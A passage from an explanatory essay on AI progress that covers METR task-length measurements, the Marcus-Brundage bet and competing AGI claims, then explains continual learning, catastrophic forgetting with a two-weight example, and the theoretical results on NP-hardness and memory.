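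Shortcuts explain part of the early Winograd scores, and contamination explains an unknown part of the SWE-bench scores. Neither can plausibly explain most of the progress in arithmetic, abstract puzzles and research mathematics. In those areas the models gained an ability, though often a narrower one than the test designers had hoped to measure.

### Long tasks and work that needs judgement

Reliability on long tasks has lasted better as an obstacle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it with a "time horizon", an estimate of the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people take to complete it, and most of the tasks are in software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR puts the time horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). It later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for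 recent models by up to 20%.

By May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon had grown a great deal, but METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer, so the full extent of the growth is unknown.

A success rate of one half is also much lower than most employers would accept. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, it will reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about five hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Real failures don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows how a model can complete some two-day tasks and still be unreliable on short ones.

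METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review that November, says that models' ability on tasks with automatically checkable answers was still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its researchers found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

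One likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which works well when a program can check a proof or run some code. It is harder to apply when people disagree about what a good result is. Judgements of how useful a design is are also limited as evidence, since they depend on the opinions of the researchers who read it.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own organisation's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available points. This doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks, because a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still need a person to redo it.

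AI agents look less capable when measured by the tasks they finish. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed only about one in four tasks on a University of California, Berkeley, benchmark that uses assignments from working professionals. Both results cover particular collections of tasks, and neither team claims to have sampled the whole economy.

Even these weaknesses are changing. Before Astra's release, Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI systems were worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, and still often failed at simple web navigation. By September, OpenAI was demonstrating Astra booking a tennis court and searching for food while it handled other tasks. A company's own demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, and Axios notes that it remains to be seen whether Astra can do such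 things in the real world without critical errors. Todd also listed the inability to learn from experience over more than about a week, an obstacle closely related to continual learning.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, turned a list of missing abilities into a bet. They agreed the terms in December 2024. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At these odds, the bet favours Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning.

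| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; put published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

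A panel of judges will decide the bet, which may take months. The systems may be adapted to a task with modest resources, with a suggested amount of a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten completely separate systems would not count.

*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. By his own count, he was right. In his first reaction to Astra, reproduced in gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. On 6 September, according to Diario TI, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two. The judges have not ruled on any task, so his estimate is only the opinion of one party to the bet.

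Several items are harder than they sound because they are partly tests of reliability. A chatbot can write a legal brief or summarise a novel, but the tasks require briefs with no invented cases, code with no bugs and answers that are reliably right. This helps to explain why models that score highly on other tests have not clearly passed these. The last task, converting mathematical proofs into a machine-checkable form, may be the closest to completion, since AI companies already publish such versions of their models' own proofs. To pass, however, a system must convert proofs from all 20 papers in a set that covers different areas of mathematics.

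Requiring eight of the ten tasks makes the bet a poor test of whether AI has reached an ordinary human level. A system that passed all six tasks in the first two groups would still need two from the third, and hardly anyone could do two of those. Marcus could therefore win even if a system matched most professionals at their own jobs. Metaculus forecasters seem to have taken this difficulty seriously. In January 2025, they gave Marcus an 83% chance on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, even though they put the chance that AI would read novels reliably before 2030 at 99%.

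### Has AGI arrived?

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, how soon AI could start and grow a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." According to Fortune (2026), he added that the company wouldn't have to keep its value, and few researchers accept this definition of AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Huang also put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

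On 6 September, three days after OpenAI announced Astra, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived, this time without defining it. Information Age reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

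Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Marcus about the missing definition but sides with Huang on the conclusion. Forrester, a research company, defined AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It judges that Astra just reaches the first of four stages, since Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. The verdict depends on which standard one chooses:

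| Standard | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|
| Build a company briefly worth $1 billion | Yes, according to Huang in March 2026 |
| Forrester's first stage | Yes, barely, according to Forrester |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's definition) | "Clearly not reached", according to Todd, before Astra |
| Eight of the ten tasks in the bet | No; one or two at most, by Marcus's estimate |

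OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most valuable work, is awkward for Brockman. A model that earns 65% of the points on one organisation's tasks, by the standards that organisation sets for its staff, doesn't obviously meet it. Forrester's first stage, by contrast, lets a system qualify as AGI without much generality, because the system has to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision.

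Forrester accuses independent experts of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, and says that Marcus helped to write the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published but then shifted the debate to the tasks in his bet. Marcus and Brundage agreed on those tasks ten months before the definition appeared, so the dates don't support the second charge. Forrester is right, though, that several of the ten tasks demand more than human-level generality. People who accept every score reported for Astra can therefore still disagree about whether AGI is here or years away, depending on which list they think it has to complete.

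## Continual learning as a listed obstacle and as a hard problem

Continual learning means learning tasks one after another while staying good at the earlier ones. It appears on nearly every list of obstacles. Hendrycks and colleagues define memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, as the ability to "continually learn new information". Six years ago, three researchers claimed to have proved that optimal continual learning is NP-hard.

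*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of the problem. Tasks arrive one after another, and at each step the learner has the data for the current task but little or none from earlier ones. It must keep its total error low across all the tasks so far. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Training a neural network on a new task changes weights that the old tasks depend on, and performance on the old tasks collapses.

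Language models also lose earlier abilities when they are trained on new tasks. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models of one to seven billion parameters on a series of instruction-following tasks. The models got worse at reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge, and the larger models lost more than the smaller ones.

### Forgetting with two weights

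A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With weights (1, 0), it correctly gives 1 on the input (1, 0). It now has to learn to give 0 on the input (1, 1), where it currently gives 1. The smallest correction lowers both weights by the same amount a:

(1 − a) + (0 − a) = 0, so a = 0.5

The new weights are (0.5, −0.5). They give the right answer on (1, 1), but on (1, 0) the model now gives 0.5 instead of 1. The weights (1, −1) would have been right on both.

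So the tasks don't conflict, and the model has enough capacity for both. The forgetting came from the update rule, which moved the model to the nearest solution of the new task and kept no record of the old task.

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) analyses linear models like this one. One remedy is to alternate between the tasks. Correcting the first answer again gives (1, −0.5), and correcting the second gives (0.75, −0.75). The error on the first task halves in every round, and by the tenth it is below 0.001. Another remedy is to remember which changes don't affect the earlier task. The first task depends only on the first weight, so the learner can leave that weight alone, lower the second, and reach (1, −1) directly. Peng and colleagues prove that this method, called orthogonal gradient descent, finds a solution to all the tasks if they are linear and such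 a solution exists.

Sometimes no weights satisfy both tasks. If the second task had been to give 0 on the input (1, 0), for example, the model would have to forget one of the tasks unless something else in the input showed which one it was doing.

### Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe's definitions

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, define the problem broadly enough to cover any method. The learner has parameters θ and may carry any other information from task to task, such as old examples. After each task it updates both. A criterion decides whether θ is good enough on a given task, and SATₜ is the set of all parameter settings that are good enough on task t. The learner is optimal if, after every task,

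θₜ ∈ SAT₁ ∩ SAT₂ ∩ … ∩ SATₜ

for every sequence of tasks that the definition permits. In the two-weight example, SAT₁ contains all weights of the form (1, b), SAT₂ contains all weights of the form (a, −a), and only (1, −1) is in both.

The criterion for an "optimal" learner can allow errors up to any chosen size, so it is less strict than the word suggests. It is still demanding, because the learner must satisfy it on every earlier task, whatever sequence comes up. If the definition is taken literally, no learner is optimal when some permitted sequence has no single solution that works for all its tasks. The natural fix is to require success only when such a solution exists.

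### Where the NP-hardness comes from

Tasks that are easy separately can be hard to combine. Suppose a learner's parameters are true-or-false variables, and each task is to satisfy a single clause such as "a or not b or c". Any one task is easy, since setting one variable correctly is enough. But a learner that could always find a setting that satisfies all the tasks so far, whenever one exists, would solve 3-SAT.

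Knoblauch and colleagues make a similar argument with geometric shapes instead of clauses. Finding a point in two sets is at least as hard as deciding whether the sets overlap. They conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets SATₜ can be any polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids, in any number of dimensions. They say the same of tropical hypersurfaces, which are surfaces made of flat pieces joined at angles. Their example for polytopes is a linear model that must predict every data point to within a margin ε, and they describe this problem as NP-hard "even for extremely simple models".

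The linear example appears to be wrong. Each data point gives two linear inequalities, which keep the prediction within ε of the correct value. To combine two tasks, one puts their inequalities in a single list, as the reference page *Is there any efficient algorithm to compute the intersection of two polytopes* explains. Finding weights that satisfy the combined list, or showing that there are none, is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

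For polytopes, Knoblauch and colleagues rely on Tiwary's *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* (2008). But Tiwary shows that computing all the corners or all the faces of the intersection is NP-hard when one polytope is given by its corners and the other by its faces. Finding one point in the intersection is a different problem. A cube in 100 dimensions, for example, has about 10³⁰ corners, but its centre is easy to find. Peng and colleagues repeat the claim about polytopes, and *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) repeats the claim about linear models.

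This objection doesn't affect tropical hypersurfaces, for which Knoblauch and colleagues use a separate result. The switches also show that some continual learning problems are NP-hard. However, the difficulty doesn't come from learning in sequence, because someone who received all the clauses at once would still have to solve 3-SAT. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that continual learning takes more computation than ordinary training on a mixture of tasks, which developers do routinely. Like other NP-hardness results, it also concerns the worst case rather than the tasks that usually arise.

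Peng and colleagues say that assuming a common solution exists "sidesteps" the NP-hardness. The assumption makes their linear tasks easy to analyse, but in general, knowing that a solution exists doesn't make it easy to find. If a fast learner could solve every satisfiable set of clauses, running it on any set and checking its answer would show whether that set was satisfiable.

### Why an optimal learner needs perfect memory

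The result about memory is more specific to continual learning, because a learner that has all the data at once doesn't need to remember any of it. Knoblauch and colleagues group parameter settings that do equally well on every permitted task. A learner has perfect memory if its parameters and anything else it has stored are enough to reconstruct at least one member of every group that the tasks so far have not ruled out.

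After the first task in the two-weight example, every pair (1, b) is still a solution. Suppose the learner remembers only that the pairs with b between −10 and 10 work. A later task might require an output of 20 on the input (0, 1), which only b = 20 gives. The learner would not know that (1, 20) also solves the first task. Any solution to the tasks so far might be the only one that also solves the later tasks, so an optimal learner must keep track of all of them.

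The proof assumes that for every group of equivalent solutions, some finite series of tasks would rule out all other solutions. It also assumes that the learner's record contains no solution already ruled out, and that a solution never returns once it leaves the record. The first assumption matters most because, if future tasks were always similar to past ones, the learner could safely forget many solutions it would never need.

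Perfect memory does not require storing all the data. In the example, the note "the first weight must be 1" is enough. For a linear model with n weights, the method of Peng and colleagues stores at most about n² numbers, however many tasks there are. This limit is about a million numbers for 1,000 weights and 10¹⁸ for a billion weights.

*Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) cites the theorem to support comparing new methods with "cumulative" training, which saves all the data so far and retrains the model from scratch after each task. The dissertation treats cumulative training as an upper bound on performance but rejects it as a practical method because the data would keep growing.

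### Learners that are good but not optimal

The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that meets the criterion only on most earlier tasks, or only in most task sequences. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximation algorithms with proven guarantees, and that nobody had tried to find one for continual learning.

One way to get a guarantee is to restrict the solutions the learner considers. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* allows each weight a range of values, so the solutions for each task form a box. The overlap of two boxes is another box, which is easy to compute, but a box leaves out some solutions. If the two-weight model may be wrong by up to 0.1 on either task, a learner could restrict the first weight to between 0.95 and 1.05 and the second to between −1.05 and −0.95. Every pair in that box is good enough, but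 so is (0.9, −0.9), which lies outside it and might be required for a later task.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, prove a limit for learners that are allowed some error. The learner sees k tasks once each and must end up with an error rate of at most ε on every one. They show that in the worst case it needs memory of the order of

k · d · b / ε bits,

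where b is the number of bits in one example and d measures how rich the set of possible rules is. Memory grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so the learner gains nothing by sharing what it stores between them.

In a simplified version of their construction, every example in the first k tasks has the label 1, so a learner can get them all right by always answering 1, without remembering any examples. The last task presents many new examples from the domain of one earlier task, all with the label 0. To tell the old examples from the new ones, the learner must have kept details of that earlier task. It couldn't have known which task this would be, so it must have kept details of all of them.

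Chen and colleagues write that this strongly suggests the problem is intractable. But memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks does not make a problem intractable in the usual sense. With 100 tasks, an error rate of 1%, and d and b both 1,000, the formula gives 10¹⁰ bits, ignoring a constant factor. That is 1.25 gigabytes, which a phone can store.

The requirement also shrinks if the learner can go through the tasks more than once. With c passes, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm in which (k/ε)^(2/c) replaces k/ε, apart from factors that grow more slowly. In the same example, k/ε is 10,000, so four passes reduce this factor to 100 and eight reduce it to 10. People also revisit old tasks, since few jobs involve each kind of problem only once.

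### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

Replay mixes some old examples, or imitations of them, into the training data for each new task. Hou and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues continued training models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters on new text. Ibrahim's group raised the learning rate again at the start and included a small amount of the original text. The models learned from the new text with almost no loss of performance on the old.

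Other methods protect the weights that earlier tasks rely on. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how important each weight is to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. This works perfectly in the two-weight example, because only the first weight matters to the first task. It fails if the tasks come in the opposite order. The weights then start at (0, 0), which correctly gives 0 on the input (1, 1), and the model has to learn to give 1 on the input (1, 0). Both weights matter equally to the old task, so both get the same protection. If that protection is weak, the weights move to (1, 0) and the model forgets the old task, and if it is strong, the model can't learn the new one. Raising the first weight and lowering the second by the same amount would teach the new task without affecting the old one, but a separate importance score for each weight can't represent that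 combined change.

Knoblauch and colleagues think their theorem explains why a large comparison in 2019 found replay much more reliable than methods that restrict changes to the weights. Replay preserves an approximate record of the old tasks, whereas restricting weight changes relies on an assumption about how the solutions of different tasks overlap. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not cover learners whose memory is only approximately perfect.

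Recent work on language models suggests that the source of the training examples also matters. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples from elsewhere, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own answers. According to Hou and colleagues, Shenfeld's team found that forgetting depends on how much the model's outputs on the new task change, and that reinforcement learning tends to change them less. This relationship can't hold in every case. In the two-weight example, (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1) give the same output on the new task, but only one of them causes forgetting.

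Some apparent forgetting is also recoverable. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that part of the measured drop in performance on old tasks occurred because models no longer properly applied knowledge they still had. Freezing the network's lowest layers during training largely prevented this.

### Notes, long contexts and learning during use

A system can also keep its weights fixed and store what it learns elsewhere. Some AI agents write notes about earlier work and search them later, while others save skills as programs. One agent, Voyager, writes code as it explores its environment and keeps the useful parts in a library, so a new skill doesn't overwrite an old one. As a collection of notes grows, searches increasingly return outdated or unreliable entries, so a system called MemoryBank lets information fade unless later conversations reinforce it.

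If there isn't too much material, a model can instead reread it all in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Hou and colleagues mention windows of a million tokens or more, but add that models use information in some parts of a long context better than in others. An employee who wrote 2,000 words of notes a day would fill a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, in 375 working days. An agent that records every action would fill the window much sooner and then have to summarise its records. If the summary leaves out the reason for an earlier decision, the agent may later reverse that decision.

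Test-time training changes some of the weights while people are using the model. One version compresses a long text into temporary weights as the model reads. Another, TTRL (2025), gives a model questions without answers, has it answer each one many times, and rewards the answers that agree with the majority. This works only if the majority is usually right. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 25 independent attempts is right about 85% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only about 15% of the time, so training usually reinforces the wrong answer.

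SKILL0 (2026) combines the approaches. The agent first builds a library of written skills, then gradually trains on them until they are in its weights.

### Is external memory enough?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is the main obstacle to AGI. He regards prompts and long contexts as fragile substitutes that don't work well outside text-based tasks such as programming. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that continual learning is a problem of building systems rather than a learning problem. As Hou and colleagues summarise his view, a combination of models, memory and search will become indistinguishable from a system that learns continually, given enough context and computation. On this view, engineers don't need to make it learn the way people do.

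Hou and colleagues are closer to Patel's view. They accept that external memory already provides part of what continual learning would, but deny that the two are the same, partly because people write many of the instruction files and tool lists that improve an agent. That is a fair point about current products, but external memory doesn't have to depend on people, since Voyager writes its own skills. Hou and colleagues also argue that notes written for one project transfer badly to another, while abilities in the weights transfer more easily. But notes transfer better when a company replaces its model, because the new model can read the old one's notes but usually can't use its weight updates.

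Lambert's position gains further support if general intelligence means the ability to perform cognitive tasks, because then it doesn't matter where a system stores what it has learned. The storage location doesn't matter for the theorem about perfect memory either, because Knoblauch and colleagues count any stored information as part of the learner's memory, whether it is in the weights or in a file. A system that saved everything would meet their memory requirement even with its weights frozen.

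Some evidence supports his view. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness preserved its internal state, even though its weights were the same. This shows that better record-keeping helps a model finish short games, but it doesn't show that record-keeping can replace months of experience in a job.

The harder problem for external memory is finding the few stored notes that bear on the current task, which is a practical version of Fodor's worry about relevance. A search for notes about a cup may miss the one about the spoon resting in it. Some skills are also difficult to write down. People don't learn to ride a bicycle by reading notes, and an experienced editor may know that a paragraph is wrong before she can explain why. Training can put such skills into a model's weights without anyone describing them.

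Patel adds that if models could learn on the job, a company could combine what all the copies of its model had learned, so that one model would in effect learn every job. Copies can share notes too, but the notes from a million jobs won't fit in any context window.

External memory therefore looks sufficient for facts and written procedures, but doubtful for skills that depend on long practice. Ordinary benchmarks can't settle this because they measure what a model can do at release. Hou and colleagues want tests of how much an agent improves over a long series of connected tasks. Researchers could run the same model through such a series twice, once with frozen weights and a good memory system, and once with the same memory system plus weight updates. Hou and colleagues say that the few methods that let an agent improve its own memory or tools without human editing are still far from mature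 in evaluation and reproducibility.

### What the theorem and the list each contribute

The list includes a gap that the theorem can't explain. Some of the memory tests that Hendrycks and colleagues describe require a system to recall the gist of a story, a user's preferences or the steps of a procedure. All of that would fit in a few pages of text, and no theorem shows that remembering it is hard. GPT-5 scored zero because of how OpenAI had built and deployed it, not because of a computational limit.

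But the list doesn't explain what goes wrong when a model continues to learn. The two-weight example shows that a model with enough capacity can still forget, and the results on memory show that a learner without enough stored information must fail on some sequences, whatever its update rule. These results give researchers a reason to keep old data or a good summary of it, and to let learners revisit old tasks. A researcher who knew only the score might have concluded instead that models needed more capacity, or that training on new data would be enough.

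The list also does not specify which remedy to choose. A system could pass many of the storage tests by saving notes to a file, even if training it on a new job would damage its old skills. To detect that damage, testers would have to repeat the tests of its other abilities after it learned something new.
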